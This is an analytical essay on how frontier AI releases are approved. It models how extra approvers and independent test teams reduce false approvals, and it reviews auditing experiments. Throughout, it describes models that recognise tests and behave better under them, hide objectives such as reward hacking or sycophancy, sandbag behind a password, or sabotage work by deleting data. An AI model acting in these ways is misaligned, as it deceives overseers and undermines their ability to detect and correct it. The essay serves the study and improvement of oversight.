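| OpenAI's advisory group | Recommends | Capabilities and safeguards reports | OpenAI, sometimes outsiders | Can request more | OpenAI leaders whom the chief executive or designate appoints |
| OpenAI's chief executive or designate | Approves | The group's recommendation and reasons | OpenAI, sometimes outsiders | Through staff | OpenAI |
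| OpenAI's board committee | Reviews; the board can reverse | Reports it requests, Transluce's full findings | OpenAI, Transluce | None described | Board members |
| Anthropic's two officials (version 2.2) | Approved jointly | Capability and safeguards reports | Anthropic | Through staff | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's trust | No vote | Briefings and Risk Reports | Anthropic | Can request an outside review | Outside trustees |
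| Anthropic's outside reviewers | Advise | Risk Reports | Anthropic | None promised | Experts whom Anthropic picks and the trust approves |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Approve | Safety cases | Google | Through staff | Google |
| Apollo | Advises | Selected training, test and monitoring records | OpenAI, Apollo | Yes, within agreed access | Apollo |
| METR | Advises | Records of one training run | OpenAI, METR | Yes, within that run | METR |
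| Goodfire | Advises | Analyses of models' internal workings | Goodfire | Yes | Goodfire |
| Transluce | Advises | Selected alignment tests and transcripts | OpenAI, Transluce | Yes, some | Transluce staff whom OpenAI approves |
| UK and US government institutes | Advise | Their own tests | The institutes | Yes | Government |
| Outside auditors | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Outside firms |

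Everyone in the table who can approve a release works for the developer and relies mainly on the developer's tests. The participants with the most independent evidence have no vote, so their findings can prevent a false approval only if the decision-maker receives them in time and acts on them.

OpenAI's advisory group helps decide which dangers to test for by approving the company's *threat models*, which describe how a model could cause severe harm. The same group later assesses models against them. If a threat model leaves out a plausible route to harm, the tests may not cover it, and the chief executive and the board committee would read reports with the same gap.

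Some outside testers work with more than one developer. Apollo has assessed models for both OpenAI and Google, and the UK institute has tested models from both. This work gives them experience that a newcomer would lack, but a weakness in their methods could lead to mistakes at several companies. Apollo has also done joint research with OpenAI on preventing and detecting deceptive behaviour. That research helps Apollo know where to look, but the two may now share some assumptions.

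Even testers with nothing else in common examine the same model. If it recognises tests and behaves better during them, separate teams using different methods could all get falsely reassuring results. Apollo Research lists this among the reasons that testing a finished model is not enough, and its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. Adding another team and another test may not solve the problem. Records of how models behaved during training and ordinary work inside the company are more promising, because a model is less likely to mistake those situations for tests.

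## Which added approval reduces the risk of a bad release most?

An approval based on a second team's own tests usually reduces the risk more than another approval based on the first team's report. In the example below, a single approver lets through 11.6% of unsafe models. A second approver who reads the same report lowers that to 7.1%, while one who relies on a separate team's tests lowers it to 2.9%.

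### Three ways to miss a hazard

The earlier model, in which approvers share one report, included two kinds of error. In an *evidence miss*, which has probability *m*, the report does not show the hazard. In a *reading error*, which has probability *b*, an approver says yes although the report shows the hazard. The model left out hazards that no available test method would show. Such a hazard is a *shared blind spot* and has probability *c*. All other hazards are *testable*.

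With *c* included, the probability that *n* approvers all pass an unsafe model is

P(false approval) = c + (1 − c)[m + (1 − m)bⁿ].

Now suppose each approver relies on a different team, which runs its own tests. One team and its approver together pass a testable hazard with probability *m* + (1 − *m*)*b*. If their failures are independent of the other teams', the result for *t* teams is

P(false approval) = c + (1 − c)[m + (1 − m)b]ᵗ.

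The table uses 2% for *c* and 5% for both *m* and *b*. These values are illustrative, as are any unsourced values below. A release goes ahead only if every approver says yes.

| Arrangement | Unsafe models released |
|---|---|
| One team, one approver | 11.6% |
| One team, two approvers | 7.1% |
| One team, three approvers | 6.9% |
| Two teams, one approver each, evidence misses correlated at 0.3 | 4.2% |
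| Two teams, one approver each, independent | 2.9% |
| Three teams, one approver each, independent | 2.1% |

A third reader of the same report adds almost nothing. A second team can find some hazards missing from the report. A third team helps much less, because little risk remains outside the blind spot after two independent teams, and no number of teams can bring the rate below 2%.

The second team can be useful even if it is only partly independent of the first. At a correlation of 0.3, both teams miss 1.7% of testable hazards, compared with 0.25% if they were independent, but the risk of a bad release is still well below the 7.1% for two readers of one report. At a correlation of 0.8, the risk is 6.3%. In the worst case, an equally good second team misses exactly the same hazards as the first, and the risk is 7.1%, the same as with a second reader.

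Much of this gain comes from the second team's evidence, so a company can get some of it without giving that team a vote. Suppose a single approver reads both teams' reports and refuses if either shows a hazard. If the approver misreads the two reports independently, 2.9% of unsafe models get through, the same as with two approvers. But someone who dismisses a hazard in one report may well dismiss it in the other. If that always happens, 7.1% get through. Even then, only 2.5% get through if two approvers each read both reports. It is therefore worth giving both reports to both approvers, provided that they do not see each other's verdicts first.

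### When a second reader is enough

If *c*, *m* and *b* are all small, a second reader lowers the false-approval rate by roughly *b*, and a second team lowers it by roughly *b* + *m*. The exact difference between these reductions is (1 − *c*)*m*(1 − *m*)(1 − *b*)², which is 4.2 percentage points in the example. The choice therefore depends mainly on *m*, how often the tests miss hazards.

| Blind spot *c* | Evidence miss *m* | Reading error *b* | One approver | With a second reader | With a second team |
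|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 5% | 11.6% | 7.1% | 2.9% |
| 2% | 5% | 20% | 25.5% | 10.6% | 7.6% |
| 2% | 1% | 20% | 22.4% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| 2% | 20% | 5% | 25.5% | 21.8% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 10.9% |

When the tests are excellent and the approvers careless, as in the third row, adding a second reader reduces the risk almost as much as adding a second team and costs far less. This could happen in practice. The nuclear handbook's estimate that checkers miss 10% to 20% of errors in routine checks would put *b* well above 5%.

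In the fourth row, the tests miss one testable hazard in five, and a second reader barely helps. In the last row, the blind spot accounts for most of the remaining risk even with two teams. Reducing the blind spot requires a new test method. Until one exists, the company could limit the release so that an undiscovered hazard does less harm.

### Outside assessors who see less

A company's own staff know its models better than outsiders do, and outsiders may have too little access to run good tests. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an auditor with a million documents can be as helpless as one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

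The time a reviewer has also matters. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought they were useless to attackers. According to OpenAI, the centre found a way around the product's protections only after further analysis. Early access had also helped it understand how the system worked.

Suppose an outside assessor's tests miss 20% of testable hazards, four times as many as the developer's, and the approver who relies on them misreads 5% of the reports that show a hazard. Together, the assessor and approver wrongly approve 24% of unsafe models with a testable hazard. If their errors are independent of the developer's, adding them still cuts the risk from 11.6% to 4.3%. A second reader of the developer's report would reduce the risk as much only if the assessor and approver wrongly approved about 54% of those models.

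The break-even point is so high because the second approver matters only when the first has missed a hazard. About half the testable hazards that the first approver misses are not in the developer's report, so a second reader of that report misses them too. The second reader also occasionally repeats the first's reading errors, which brings the total to 54% of the testable hazards the first missed. A mediocre assessor with separate evidence can easily miss fewer.

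The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the outsider's tests miss hazards independently of the developer's. If the outsider's tests miss everything the developer's tests miss, and other hazards as well, the risk is 7.8%, slightly higher than with a second reader. If the outsider's tests miss 20% of hazards overall, adding the outsider reduces the risk less than adding a second reader once those tests miss more than about 84% of the hazards that the developer's tests missed. A company choosing an assessor should therefore ask which hazards the assessor could find that its own staff could not, as well as how skilled the assessor is.

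Closer access can improve an outsider's tests but make the outsider's mistakes more like the developer's. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among employees invites "cultural capture", and Chiodo worries that auditors will befriend the people they should criticise. In the example, if access makes the outsider's tests as good as the developer's but their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the risk is 4.2%, almost the same as the 4.3% with the weaker but independent assessor.

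Internal and external testers may both miss some hazards because the model behaves differently when it recognises who is asking. Krywko reports that Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer supposed AI-lab employees more cautiously. If a model takes both teams for lab staff, their tests could share this bias. Chiodo suggests sampling the model's behaviour when it does not think it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of use do not reveal new problems before they happen.

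An outside auditor may also be only a second reader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant company deception. The paper treats the first level as the most that current practice achieves and the top two as not yet feasible. It also recommends that auditors define their own measures instead of validating the company's choices, which would turn a second reader into a second team. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more demand for audits, but the calculation supports this recommendation without relying on their judgment.

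### What each remedy changes

Companies can also improve the approvals they already have. The table shows which part of the calculation each remedy affects and what it could achieve in the example.

| Remedy | What it changes | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | A testable hazard must get past two teams, so one evidence miss (*m*) is no longer enough | 2.9% instead of 7.1% with a second reader |
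| Different test methods | Overlap between the teams' evidence misses, and *c* if a method is new | From 4.2% to 2.9% if they remove a correlation of 0.3 |
| Access to raw results | The part of *m* that arises when the team summarises its tests | From 7.1% to 4.0% if two-thirds of misses arise there |
| Verdicts recorded before discussion | Overlap between approvers' reading errors | From 8.5% to 7.1% if they remove a correlation of 0.3 |
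| Planted hazards | Nothing directly, but they help to measure *m* and *b* | None until the company acts on the results |

### Separate tests and different methods

In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic had four teams search the same model for a hidden objective. The objective was *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how the model's answers are scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

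A company that hired one of those teams at random would have had a one-in-four chance of missing the objective, while hiring any two would have been enough to find it. But the exercise is weak evidence of how often teams fail together, because that depends on whether they miss the same hazards across many models, and the exercise used only one. Even the miss rate is very uncertain, since one failure in four attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 81%.

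Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests, and to resist confessing it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times per model with each of several sets of tools.

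Some tools found behaviours that others almost always missed. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation but showed it only when discussing specific laws. An investigator that could only chat with the models identified this in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 14 of 16 when it also had a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Tools of that kind did not help with models that gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. Getting those models to write the user's next message did help, since it led them to invent users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

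A tool that is worse on average can still be the better addition. One tool gave the investigator summaries of test conversations that another AI agent, Petri, had held with the model. Overall, the investigator succeeded less often with Petri's summaries (30.9%) than without them (35.5%), but it found different things:

| Hidden behaviour | Found by chatting alone | Found with Petri's summaries |
|---|---|---|
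| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholds help that might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

If runs on the same behaviour were independent, two chat-only investigators would both miss these behaviours 27% of the time. One investigator of each kind would both miss them 15% of the time. A company that chose its tools by average score would have picked two chat-only investigators. (The researchers singled out these two behaviours because the tools differed on them, so the benefit across all 14 would probably be smaller.)

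Different methods can also fail on the same models. The hardest models in the test had learned their behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on them was 22%, and no tool beat simple chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. This investigator missed much of what those models hid, almost regardless of which tool it used.

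*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested what happens when a model hides its abilities. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the underperforming models.

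After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and inspecting the models' internal activity, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. It had missed one underperformer and accused all three harmless models. In the next phase, the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer sharply raised the scores of the underperformer it had missed, and the team identified that model, but it was still right about only two of the five.

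A new method therefore fixed a gap in the evidence, but the team still falsely accused models of hiding their abilities. An approver who relied on this team would have refused safe models. For a capability test, however, knowing whether a model was hiding its abilities may matter less than its score. Training on one correct answer restored the full performance of every underperforming model, so approvers could have learned what the models were able to do without knowing whether they had been hiding it. Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities may be easier to elicit from a password-locked model than from one that hides them for its own reasons.

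Separate teams should also use different technical set-ups. OpenAI explains in its guidance on third-party evaluations that the software around a model can change how well it uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. If both teams use the same set-up and it handicaps the model, both may underestimate what the model can do.

Working separately helps even when everyone starts from the same instructions. Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using AI-written programs and found that the average program failed on 387 of a million inputs. The majority vote of three programs failed on an average of 131, and for 68% of the possible groups of three it never failed. Teams that separately test for the same list of hazards could benefit similarly, at least for the hazards on the list.

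### Access to raw results

Sometimes the tests reveal a hazard that the report omits. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) found this in a trial of Anthropic's auditing process, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations and produced a summary and average scores for each model. A human auditor who did not know which models were saboteurs had two hours to classify all five.

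The human got all five right, but the summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the automated auditor had flagged individual incriminating conversations but left them out of its overall summary. The human found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An approver who read only the summaries would have had no clear reason to refuse those two models.

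Both misses in this trial happened because the summary left out what the tests had found. In other cases the tests may find nothing, so suppose that only two-thirds of evidence misses arise at the summary stage. A second approver who reads the raw results and misses 5% of the hazards in them lowers the risk in the example to 4.0%, compared with 7.1% for one who reads the report. Raw results are harder to read, but even if the approver misses 20% of the hazards in them, the risk falls to 5.2%. Access to raw results can therefore give a company more than half the benefit of a second team without any new tests.

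Two misses are too few to estimate the true share, and these saboteurs did not try to hide. Treutlein and colleagues expect that models whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch, because an auditor might have to compare average performance across many tasks instead of finding one incriminating conversation. The summaries also failed partly because even the harmless versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. If the harmless versions had behaved better, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs.

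A reader without raw results can still notice that the tests might be too weak. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It found the evidence generally clear, but disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, meaning how likely it was to reveal a problem. This criticism of *m* can persuade a developer to run better tests, but the reviewer's approval alone does not lower *m*.

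Developers have shown that they can share more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave one outside team access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested during its pilot at OpenAI, which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. Approvers could use such a list to judge which hazards the team could not have found.

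### Recording verdicts before discussion

If approvers copy each other, a second reader reduces the risk less than calculated. With a correlation of 0.3 between their reading errors, two readers of one report pass 8.5% of unsafe models instead of 7.1%. If the second always copies the first, they pass 11.6%, the same as a single reader.

In 2007, the US Food and Drug Administration switched its advisory committees from voting aloud, one member after another, to voting all at once. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 meetings held before and after the change. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%.

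The committees' recommendations also seem to have improved. A boxed warning is the strongest safety notice on a drug's label. Among drugs that a committee recommended and the agency approved without a boxed warning, 14 of 43 later received one under the old system, compared with 6 of 68 under the new system. Withdrawals from the market fell from 6 of 70 approved drugs to 5 of 145, but the difference was not statistically significant. The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they had not simply become stricter.

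Less copying explains only part of the fall in unanimity. The study attributes most of it to broader discussions. After the change, members covered more varied topics and asked each other more questions, and quieter members spoke more. Members who must vote without first seeing the others' votes have more reason to find out beforehand what the others know. In the three-layer model, this could lower each approver's reading error as well as the overlap between their errors.

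Because the study compares two periods, the change in unanimity could have other causes. For example, the FDA was gradually tightening its conflict-of-interest rules, although the change also appeared when the researchers compared meetings with the same chair. The FDA evidence supports simultaneous voting after a discussion, which is different from recording verdicts before one.

*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* gives another reason to do that. It examined an FDA panel on heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005. Members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, even when everyone voted at the same time. Simultaneous voting apparently did not remove the influence of earlier speakers.

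A company could ask each approver for a written verdict with reasons before they discuss the release, and a final verdict afterwards. The discussion would let approvers pool what they know, and the first verdicts would preserve objections that a confident colleague might talk someone out of. The company could also compare the first verdicts to see how often two approvers make the same mistake before either has influenced the other.

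### Are the inputs only guesses?

The values of *c*, *m* and *b* in these examples are guesses, and the percentages depend on them. But a second team would reduce the risk more than a second reader for any values, provided that the second team is as good as the first and catches some of what the first misses. If each team's tests missed half of all testable hazards, which is close to the AI investigator's average on the easiest group of models in *AuditBench*, one approver would pass 53% of unsafe models. Adding a second reader would reduce that to 51%, and adding a second team would reduce it to 29%.

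To decide whether a second team is worth its cost, however, a company needs to know roughly how large *m* is and how far the teams' errors overlap. It cannot learn this from its releases. Suppose two approvers each pass 10% of unsafe models. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they both pass 3.7%, so the chance of seeing no joint false approval in *N* unsafe candidates is 0.963 to the power *N*. This chance stays above 5% until *N* reaches 80, so the company would need about 80 unsafe candidates with no joint false approval to reject a correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% level.

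Even that understates the difficulty. Approvers with independent errors would jointly pass 1% of unsafe models, so they would have only a 45% chance of reviewing 80 without a joint failure. If each approver individually passed 1% of unsafe models, the company would need 975 candidates. Few developers have publicly refused even one major release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The joint failures that a company most needs to know about may also never enter its records, like the cancers that both mammogram readers miss.

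### What planted hazards can measure

A company can create as many unsafe cases as its resources allow by training hazards into copies of a model and asking its evaluation teams to find them. Because it knows the right answers, it can separately measure evidence misses, where the report doesn't mention the planted hazard, and reading errors, where the report mentions it but an approver still says yes. If a team misses 3 of 60 planted hazards, the estimate of *m* is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 14%.

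Planted hazards can also reveal a strong correlation with relatively few cases. If two teams each miss 3 of the same 60 hazards, and two of those misses coincide, chance would produce that much overlap only about once in 200 trials. Showing that the correlation is low takes far more cases, because two teams that rarely miss anything will rarely miss the same hazard, whether or not their errors are related.

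The results may overstate how well the teams would find real hazards, because planted ones can be easier to find. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a model on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that such training leaves clear marks on a model's internal activity, even when the model is processing unrelated text. Across 33 models trained this way, an AI investigator that could read these marks identified the purpose of the training much better than one that could only question the model. The study concludes that the marks are artificially strong, because ordinary training uses more varied data and would leave weaker, more scattered marks. It recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training.

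The estimate of *m* also depends on how the hazards are planted. In *AuditBench*, the investigator succeeded 51% of the time on average with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. With the hardest group, it succeeded less than half as often. A company that planted all its hazards in the first way would underestimate *m*.

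Planted hazards can also be harder to detect than real ones. Taylor and colleagues' first team designed its models to defeat the second team, and the researchers think such models may be harder to detect than ones that learn to underperform by accident. They decline to estimate detection rates from their exercise because it involved only ten models (including five from a practice round) and one team of auditors. A company should therefore plant hazards in several ways and report the results for each, since an overall average would depend on the mix it chose.

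Some of the models should contain no planted hazard, because a team that always reports a problem would otherwise get a perfect score. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read 50 answers from a model with no planted trait and had to describe its hidden trait or conclude that it had none. When the model was instructed not to deny having goals, the auditor correctly found nothing in only 8% of trials. It usually reported a nonexistent goal of maximising user engagement. With two other sets of instructions, it was right about half the time. An approval based on such an auditor would stop many safe models as well as many unsafe ones.

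The blind spot *c* is the hardest input to estimate. If every team misses some of the planted hazards, the company discovers a weakness in current methods, but people can plant only the kinds of hazard they have already thought of. So the 2% in the example could be much too low, and this kind of exercise would not show it.
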